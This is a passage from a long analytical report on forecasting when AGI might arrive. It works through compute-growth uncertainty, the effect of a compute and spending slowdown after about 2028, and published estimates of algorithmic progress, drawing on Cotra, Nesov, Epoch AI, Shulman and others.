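So far each order of magnitude has taken exactly one year, but the growth rate is uncertain as well. Write G for the gap in orders of magnitude and g for the growth of effective compute in orders per year. The wait is

T = G / g

A small error ΔG in the gap changes the wait by ΔG/g. A small error Δg in the growth rate changes it by about −GΔg/g², because T falls as g rises. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes, or standard deviations) add up:

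variance of T ≈ (σ_G / g)² + (G σ_g / g²)²

Here σ_G and σ_g are the standard deviations of the gap and the growth rate.

If the gap is 12 ± 4 orders of magnitude and growth is 0.55 ± 0.2 orders a year, the central estimate of the wait is 12/0.55, or about 22 years. These numbers are illustrative, but the growth rate lies between the one-third of an order a year in Cotra's projection and the recent rate of about one. Uncertainty in the requirement contributes 4/0.55 = 7.3 years of spread, and uncertainty in the growth rate contributes 12 × 0.2/0.55² = 7.9 years. Together they give a standard deviation of about 10.8 years, which is less than their sum because the errors often partly cancel.

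So an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude in the requirement matters slightly less here than an uncertainty of about a third in the growth rate. The balance depends on the size of the gap, and with the other numbers unchanged, the two contributions are equal at 11 orders of magnitude. At six, the growth rate contributes only 4 years, while the requirement still contributes 7.3.

The errors may not be independent. Davidson points out that a company will spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier spending has produced promising results. If AGI needs relatively little compute, good results should come early and attract money, so a small gap would tend to go with fast growth. With a correlation of −0.5 between the gap and the growth rate, the standard deviation rises from 10.8 to 13.2 years.

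The formula gives errors in either direction the same effect, which is inaccurate for growth. The wait is the gap divided by growth, so uncertainty about growth extends the late end of the forecast much further than the early end. With a gap of 12, raising growth from 0.55 to 0.75 shortens the wait by 6 years, from 22 to 16. Lowering it by the same amount, to 0.35, lengthens the wait by 12 years, to 34. At 0.15, the wait is 80 years.

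### Barnett's criticism of Cotra's growth rates

Cotra's main forecast uses a wide distribution for the requirement but single values for the fall in hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the growth of spending. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett argues that this leaves much of the uncertainty out of her range of dates, and that a corrected range would be both wider and later. Before reading the report, he thought AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report did not narrow that range much.

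A commenter replied that Barnett's point should raise people's probability of AGI by 2030, because wider uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The example above can test both claims. If the gap and the growth rate each follow a bell curve, the chance of AGI within a given time is as follows.

| Years from now | Growth fixed at 0.55 | Growth of 0.55 ± 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
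| 10 | 5% | 7% |
| 15 | 17% | 23% |
| 22 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 87% | 73% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Early dates do become more likely, as the commenter said. Barnett is also right that the single values leave out a great deal. The probabilities of late dates change most, with the chance of waiting more than forty years rising from under 1% to 13%. The median stays the same, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the typical date later.

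Barnett's second argument for later dates is that Cotra's hardware forecast is too optimistic. He cites an estimate that the price of computation halved every 3.5 years in the preceding decade, compared with every 2.5 years in her forecast, and expects the slower pace to continue or slow further. He put the chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80%. Epoch AI's measurements of performance per dollar have so far fit Cotra's figure better than his.

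He also suggests that algorithmic progress may depend on hardware progress. If so, the errors in the growth inputs would add up instead of cancelling. Three components, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, have a combined standard deviation of 0.17 if they are independent and 0.3 if they always move together. Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions change several inputs at once, which shows how far the date can move but not how probable each version is.

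### Superforecasters' growth rates in Cotra's model

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 provided other values for the growth inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts about existential risks and AI. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the institute put some of the answers into Cotra's model and left her distribution for the requirement unchanged.

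| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that enough compute for transformative AI is available by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar also ran the model with the ends of a 90% confidence interval around the superforecasters' medians. The most aggressive inputs gave 32% by 2050 and the most conservative gave 7%.

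Spending makes the largest difference. By 2050, it grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion at Cotra's rate, but only from $35 million to about $300 million at the superforecasters' rate. Combined with the difference in hardware prices, this means their largest training run uses over five orders of magnitude fewer operations than hers. The superforecasters expect faster algorithmic progress, but this offsets only part of the gap because Cotra's model limits how much algorithms can improve in total.

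The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the superforecasters predicted the retail price of chips, but large companies pay less, and their forecast of algorithmic progress covered only image recognition. With their forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%, defining transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year, so they evidently rejected more of the model than its growth rates.

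Some of the inputs soon proved wrong. By 2023, according to Hadshar, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. If training compute has since kept growing at least fourfold a year, the largest run in 2026 uses over 10²⁷ FLOP. That run costs more than $300 million at Cotra's price for 2025, which is about what the superforecasters' rate implies for 2050. So the input that did most to delay the date to 2090 was probably the least accurate.

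## What happens to the forecast when compute growth slows

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. More than half of the growth comes from rising budgets, which developers cannot keep raising this fast for long. Once budgets level off, each further tenfold increase will take several times as long. The date of AGI therefore depends heavily on whether the hardware requirement is small enough to meet before the slowdown.

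### Spending, performance per dollar and longer runs

The compute in a training run is the value of the chips working at once, times their speed per dollar, times the length of the run, so training compute grows by the product of the three growth factors. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023 and that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by both factors leaves growth of about 2.4-fold a year in the value of the chips working at once.

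Measured in orders of magnitude, the extra chips account for a little over half of the growth, better performance per dollar for a quarter, and longer runs for a fifth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, but for a period that starts in 2018.

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to end. A developer who starts a run today is committed to today's chips and algorithms, while one who waits can use better ones. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year and the model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to L/g^L, which is largest when L = 1/ln g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is about 4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the present trend continues,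 runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman discussed the same limit in a 2025 podcast. They thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a training run, because a model needs a lot more work before release and developers are in a hurry to sell it. If runs stopped getting longer, they expected training compute to grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year, somewhat less than the 3.6 that comes from dividing five by 1.4. They still expected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade.

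Spending has a harder limit, because the world economy grows by only a few percent a year. If a developer's chips cost $25 billion in 2026 and that figure grows 2.4-fold a year, it will reach about $160 trillion in 2036, more than the world now produces in a year, so the growth has to stop well before then. Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest economy's yearly output is about $300 billion for the United States today. The chips in the example would cost that much by 2029, although only part of their cost counts toward each run if the developer uses them for several.

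Companies may run short of money before they reach a limit of that kind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and they can do so only while investors expect AI to pay for itself.

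### Compute and chip supply in late 2026

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record may now be rising more slowly. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean the record doubles about every eleven months if no larger site opens first. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of today's largest, takes around two years to build, so most sites that will be running in 2028 must already be planned or under construction.

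OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. It used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. The company drew 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI takes this to mean that OpenAI's power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who put the company's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure.

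The chip industry is growing more slowly than OpenAI did in those years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to Epoch AI, production in 2025 was limited by the supply of fast memory and the capacity to package memory and processors together, not by the supply of processors.

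A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold needs a larger share of that supply each year. Starting from a tenth of the supply, it would need all of it within five years. So even a company with unlimited money would eventually have to slow its compute growth to the rate of chip production.

These figures describe the computers that developers own, but much less is known about how developers use them. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither the developers nor Epoch AI have published compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, so a slowdown could already have begun without showing in the fivefold trend.

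The size of the data centres gives a rough check on whether training compute can stay on trend. If Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, trained one model for three and a half months at 40% of its full speed, it would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run on the trend would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Such a run is possible, but it would take most of Colossus 2's capacity.

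### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) works out what happens once budgets stop rising. It starts with the computers that developers had used or planned to use for their largest models, and assumes that every training run lasts three and a half months.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
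| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Multiplying that yearly rate by 1.4, Epoch AI's factor for longer runs, gives almost exactly the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds. The cost grows 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considers $140 billion in 2028 "borderline plausible", but the next step, in 2030, would cost $770 billion, and he thinks nobody will pay that unless AI has become far more useful by then.

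Without larger budgets, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028, the speed of the largest system rises about 2,000-fold. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate takes about 22.6 years (ln 2000 / ln 1.4), until around 2050. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years before the slowdown and 6.8 years after it, or 5.8 years using Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar.

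Nesov also expects later compute growth to improve models less, because developers are running out of text. He estimates that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP could use about 1,400 trillion tokens if it activates only a small part of its network for each token. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. A model learns almost as much from text it has seen up to about five times as from new text, and repeating text up to about 15 times still helps somewhat. A developer with 100 trillion tokens could therefore just about meet the 2028 requirement by repeating them 14 times. Developers would have no new text for the second 2,000-fold increase, although they might use video or model-generated data.

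Several readers replied that the slowdown would be milder or would come later. One pointed out that much of the price of an AI data centre is Nvidia's profit, which competition could remove. Nesov answered that if chip makers gave up all the profit they could, systems would cost about 60% less, which would shorten the 22.6 years by only 2.8. If prices fall before 2030, developers will have more compute when the slowdown starts, and the contrast between the periods before and after it will be sharper. According to a later comment, Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, in which case removing it would shorten the delay by less than a year.

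Another reader started from chip production instead of money. In his model, training compute depends on computing power per area of chip, the chip area factories produce and the share of it used for one training run. He expected these to grow 1.35-, 1.65- and 1.5-fold a year for the next three years, or about 3.3-fold together, which is consistent with Nesov's figure. AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the leading chip maker, so it could take over capacity from other products for a while. After that, he expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and computing power per area 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold together.

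Nesov then revised his figure, noting that the largest companies of 2025 could spend three to four times as much on a project, after inflation, as the largest companies of the dot-com boom 25 years earlier. If budgets grow at a similar pace after 2028, training compute will rise about 1.55-fold a year, or tenfold every 5.3 years, and the second 2,000-fold increase will arrive around 2045. Nesov doesn't expect growth to be so smooth, because a slowdown would probably bankrupt many AI companies in the early 2030s before investment recovered.

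The slowdown could also be worse than Nesov calculated. A third reader asked why performance per dollar should keep improving at all, because chip makers pay for research out of their sales. If sales stop growing, research budgets may stop growing too, while each improvement gets harder to find. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown stronger and described his figure of 1.4 as a starting point for adjustments. Data from a long period support that figure, but the chip industry was growing for most of that time.

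AI progress would slow later than compute growth. One reader estimated in a reply that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use the largest systems they have already bought. He guessed that even if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. He also expected a shortage of chip factories from about 2028, so a slowdown might happen even if investors were eager.

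### Why a small error can cost decades

In the log-uniform example from the previous section, AGI requires at most ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the requirement is equally likely to fall within any of them. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years and by 0.3 a year afterwards. About half of the 0.3 could come from cheaper hardware and the rest from algorithms, which would probably improve more slowly too.

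Developers cover the first four orders of magnitude, which hold 40% of the probability, in four years, and the other six, which hold 60%, in twenty. They reach the median, at five orders, after 4 + 1/0.3 = 7.3 years, compared with five years if growth never slowed. If three years pass without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the fourth is 14%, as before. If the fourth also passes without AGI, the chance in the fifth drops to 5%, because developers cover only 0.3 orders of magnitude that year and six remain.

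| Fast growth lasts | Growth afterwards (orders a year) | AGI within 4 years | AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | – | 40% | 100% | 5 years |
| 4 years | 0.3 | 40% | 58% | 7.3 years |
| 4 years | 0.15 | 40% | 49% | 10.7 years |
| 2 years | 0.3 | 26% | 44% | 12 years |

Ending the fast growth two years earlier delays the median by nearly five years, which is longer than the delay from halving the growth rate that follows. This forecast therefore depends more on when budgets level off than on how fast chips improve in the 2030s.

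A slowdown also means that an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast by more years. With steady growth of one order of magnitude a year from late 2026, AGI arrives in 2030 if it needs four more orders, in 2032 if it needs six and in 2034 if it needs eight. With the slowdown, the dates are 2030, 2037 and 2044. A forecast can be wrong by seven years if it underestimates the requirement by two orders, a small error by the standards of Cotra's anchors, and by fourteen years if it underestimates it by four.

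### "This decade or bust"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew attention to this pattern in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He counts about half an order of magnitude a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms, the same total as in the example. In a section titled "It's this decade or bust", he argues that if the current rapid growth does not produce AGI, the next few orders of magnitude will take much longer.

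Aschenbrenner also called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a claim that a slowdown in compute growth cannot support by itself. As Oscar summarises the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, effective compute could grow by three to six orders of magnitude in four years, including the gains from giving models tools and better ways to work. Aschenbrenner thought that a similar increase had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student, so another might produce a system that could replace a remote worker. The 2027 date depends on that comparison, but a forecaster with no opinion about how capable the next models will be can still accept that AGI is more likely in a year of fast compute growth than in a year of slow growth.

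Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had made the argument in terms of probabilities a year earlier in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The compute used for the largest machine learning systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of those orders of magnitude took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took 13, so compute was gaining orders of magnitude about four times as fast as before.

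Shulman then considered how much compute AGI could need. He thought it very unlikely that the amount a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute would be enough. He was sure that developers could use less than it would take to repeat evolution by brute force. Evolution keeps producing the same fatal mutations, but developers don't have to keep testing designs they know will fail. Modern training also adjusts every parameter to reduce errors, and it keeps what the network has learned instead of compressing it into a small genome each generation. Shulman spread his probability roughly evenly between these two limits.

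Shulman expected the current growth in compute to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude within about ten years. Someone who assumes that people will eventually build AGI, and who spreads their probability evenly across those orders of magnitude, must then put the chance of AGI arriving in that time at about half. Shulman thought the rapid progress of language models further supported this forecast.

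Given the growth in effective compute since GPT-3, today's largest training runs are equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution. Four more years of fast growth would cover about 38% of that distance. This is less than the half Shulman estimated, because he allowed about ten years of fast growth and developers may not have that long.

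The upper limit matters more once growth slows. If the range in the example is twenty orders of magnitude instead of ten, the chance of AGI in the first four years falls from 40% to 20%, and the median wait rises from 7.3 years to 24. With steady growth, the median wait would rise only from five years to ten. People who find evolution an unconvincing upper limit therefore have good reason to expect AGI much later than Shulman did, even if they accept the rest of his argument.

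### Counting the capabilities still missing

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect compute growth to slow before AGI arrives. Both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with Patel, they estimated when AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker can do, which is a stricter standard than AGI. Erdil guessed around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier.

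Besiroglu counted the major capabilities that AI gained as training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over roughly the past decade. AI systems learned to play complex games, then to use language well, and then to reason abstractly, write code and do mathematics, which is about one major capability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. He suggested that several others might be missing, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does. But he thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took a substantial share of world output.

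Neither of them showed how this leads to 2045, but the slowdown rates from Nesov's discussion provide a test. The test assumes that compute grows by another three and a half orders of magnitude by 2030 and then 1.4- to 1.55-fold a year, and that each missing capability requires three orders of magnitude more compute.

| Capabilities missing in 2025 | Orders of magnitude needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
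| One | 3 | 2029 |
| Two | 6 | 2043–2047 |
| Three | 9 | 2059–2068 |

Erdil's date is consistent with two missing capabilities. Assuming one instead of two changes the date by about fifteen years, but nobody has a principled way to count capabilities. "Acting independently" could be one capability or several, and someone listing missing capabilities in 2015 might have divided the field quite differently.

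Patel objected that recent capabilities had needed little extra compute. Turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and teaching models to reason also seemed to take only a small part of the total. If acting independently is a similar addition to existing models, it doesn't need three more orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seems to need little compute only in hindsight. It builds on trillions of words of training data, hardware and efficient models that researchers didn't have in 2015, and developing these took the orders of magnitude of compute added since then.

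Erdil added that an impressive result in one area often fails to carry over to others. People had expected a lot from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but its methods did not work well in mathematics at first. He also mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* and got stuck in a cave for 48 hours, even though it could explain how to get through it.

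Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could finish a newly released video game that it had never read about, or if OpenAI earned about $500 billion. Models have made progress on long programming tasks since the interview. It is hard to say whether that progress counts as one of the missing capabilities, because Besiroglu wanted to see that capability well beyond software.

### A forecast for longer tasks

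*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how METR's time horizon would change if compute growth slowed. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. Forecasting this measure avoids the need to count capabilities.

In their model the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments that use an amount of compute E:

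growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

The A^β in the denominator means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, then

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

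ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, ε must have been constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. At these values, ten times the compute would lengthen the time horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stayed the same, and almost eightfold once the experiments it allows had also improved the algorithms. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow progress both directly, through training, and indirectly, by slowing the search for better algorithms.

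One test of whether ε is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. This may be because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which leaves the large ones with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

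The test is fairly weak. It covers only two model families, and the researchers mostly inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. A constant ε would also fit other models of AI progress, so they don't treat the result as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the forecast date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

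The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives in 2030, but one due in 2032 arrives in 2036. The largest models have slightly weaker results, which suggests that ε might fall as compute grows. When Whitfill and colleagues included this fall in their forecast, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

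Both the slowed and the unslowed dates depend on the seven-month doubling time. METR and others have since measured doubling times of three to four months from 2024 onward, which would make both sets of dates earlier. AI would also reach more milestones before compute growth slows, so the slowdown would delay them less.

The most important assumption is that only a lack of compute for experiments holds back better algorithms. Adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, therefore makes no difference in the model. This rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without new hardware. They say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins.

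Shulman, by contrast, expects software to drive most of the acceleration once AI can do research. A better chip design improves only chips made afterwards, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip a company already has. If he is right, developers could close much of the remaining gap in effective compute after their budgets level off, and the slowdown would matter far less.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic research as depending on labour as well as compute. They cite an estimate that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems doing research could multiply much faster than human staff. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, the effective research workforce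 would have to grow about 8.4-fold a year to offset the halving.

There are early signs of growth on that scale. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at customer prices. This doesn't measure how much of the researchers' work the agents replace. If the agents mainly speed up programming while researchers still wait for chips to run their experiments, the workforce in the equation grows much more slowly than agent usage.

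## How better algorithms lower the requirement

Better training methods lower the compute requirement every year, even though nobody knows its size. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms falls to 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

A forecaster can lower the requirement each year, or keep it fixed and count effective compute instead. Both give the same date. Suppose physical compute C grows by a factor c each year and algorithms improve by a factor a. After T years the supply is C × cᵀ and the requirement is R/aᵀ. They are equal when C × (c × a)ᵀ = R, so

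waiting time = log₁₀(R/C) / (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

If available compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the requirement threefold a year, the gap between them closes by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, with algorithms contributing about 40% of that. Forecasters who lower the requirement and also use effective compute, which already includes algorithmic progress, count the same progress twice.

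### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare how much compute successive designs need to reach the same level of performance. In a 2020 study, Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold over that period, or 1.7-fold a year. Davidson used the 44-fold figure in his 2021 report.

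Language models are harder to compare, because developers adopted better methods and larger computers at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separate the two effects as follows:

1. They take 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fit one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.
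2. They compare models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of the same generation share algorithms and data, so the differences between them show how much capability extra compute buys. On average, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.
3. They subtract the effect of compute from the capability of the best models at each date. What remains rises by 0.297 a year, and they attribute it to better algorithms.

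To gain 0.297 from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

The result depends heavily on the second step. The first two Llama generations give rates of 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Its larger models gained less from their extra compute, so the calculation attributes the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. The full range is 1× to 50×. When they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9×.

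Higher figures come from measuring catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a headline figure of 60×. The median trend in the same data is 16×, and the author expects about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A commenter on the paper thought it reasonable that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but considered that an overestimate of catch-up algorithmic progress.

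Catch-up rates are a poor guide to the date of AGI because nobody has built an AGI to copy. A developer can cheaply match a larger model by training a small one on its answers, but only once the larger model exists. Ho and colleagues leave out models trained this way for a similar reason.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree more closely, ranging from about 3× to 4× a year: one from Epoch AI, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one that Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the falling prices of open models. But the price of using a model depends on what it costs to run, so it is unclear whether the third measures training.

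| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Fall over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3× | 5× |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 26× |
| Epoch AI, language models | 3× | 730× |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 47,000× |
| MIRI, expected catch-up rate | 20× | 64 million× |

These differences also affect where a forecast starts. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is on trend for late 2026, would be equivalent to a run using 2020 algorithms and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, 3 × 10³⁰ at Epoch AI's, and 2 × 10³² at Ho and colleagues'. Even someone who knew the requirement exactly would be unsure of the remaining gap by several orders of magnitude.

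### Gains that grow with compute

All these rates are based on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

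Researchers first removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9× because their effects partly overlapped. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total gain below 100× at small scale.

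They then trained models of different sizes and found that the largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of language network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. This gain grows with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the least demanding performance target they report, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the factor would be about 77. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a similar figure for the transformer, 10× to 50× at large scale.

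The other gain that depends on scale came from correcting the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The 2020 rule gave large models too little data, and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 raised both in equal proportion. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes 352× and the new rule 3.7×. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

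When a new design's advantage grows with compute, one invention can look like steady algorithmic progress. Suppose the advantage over the old design doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by about 53% a year without any new ideas. Progress measured against the new design would be zero over the same period.

The choice of reference matters for Cotra's forecast because her requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, and developers were already using transformers by then. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a gain of only about 9.5× over an early transformer. Even if all of that gain came between 2020 and 2023, it would be 2.1× a year, closer to Cotra's 1.3× than to the sixfold estimate. But this leaves out better training data, whose contribution Gundlach and colleagues put at up to 3× but judged too uncertain to include. Epoch AI's *The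 least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

The experiments also used small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, so the figures for 2023 depend on trends continuing far beyond the range tested. If the trends continue, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, because some of that progress appears only as training runs get larger.

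### From image recognition to AGI

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found and lengthened it to two to three and a half years, for two reasons. Many researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody can yet measure whether a change brings a transformative model closer. Such a model may also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

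Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra should have raised her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress instead of lowering it. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, but the best AI systems still had a lot of room to improve. He says measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. One reason to expect this is that some gains grow with compute, and easy tasks need little compute.

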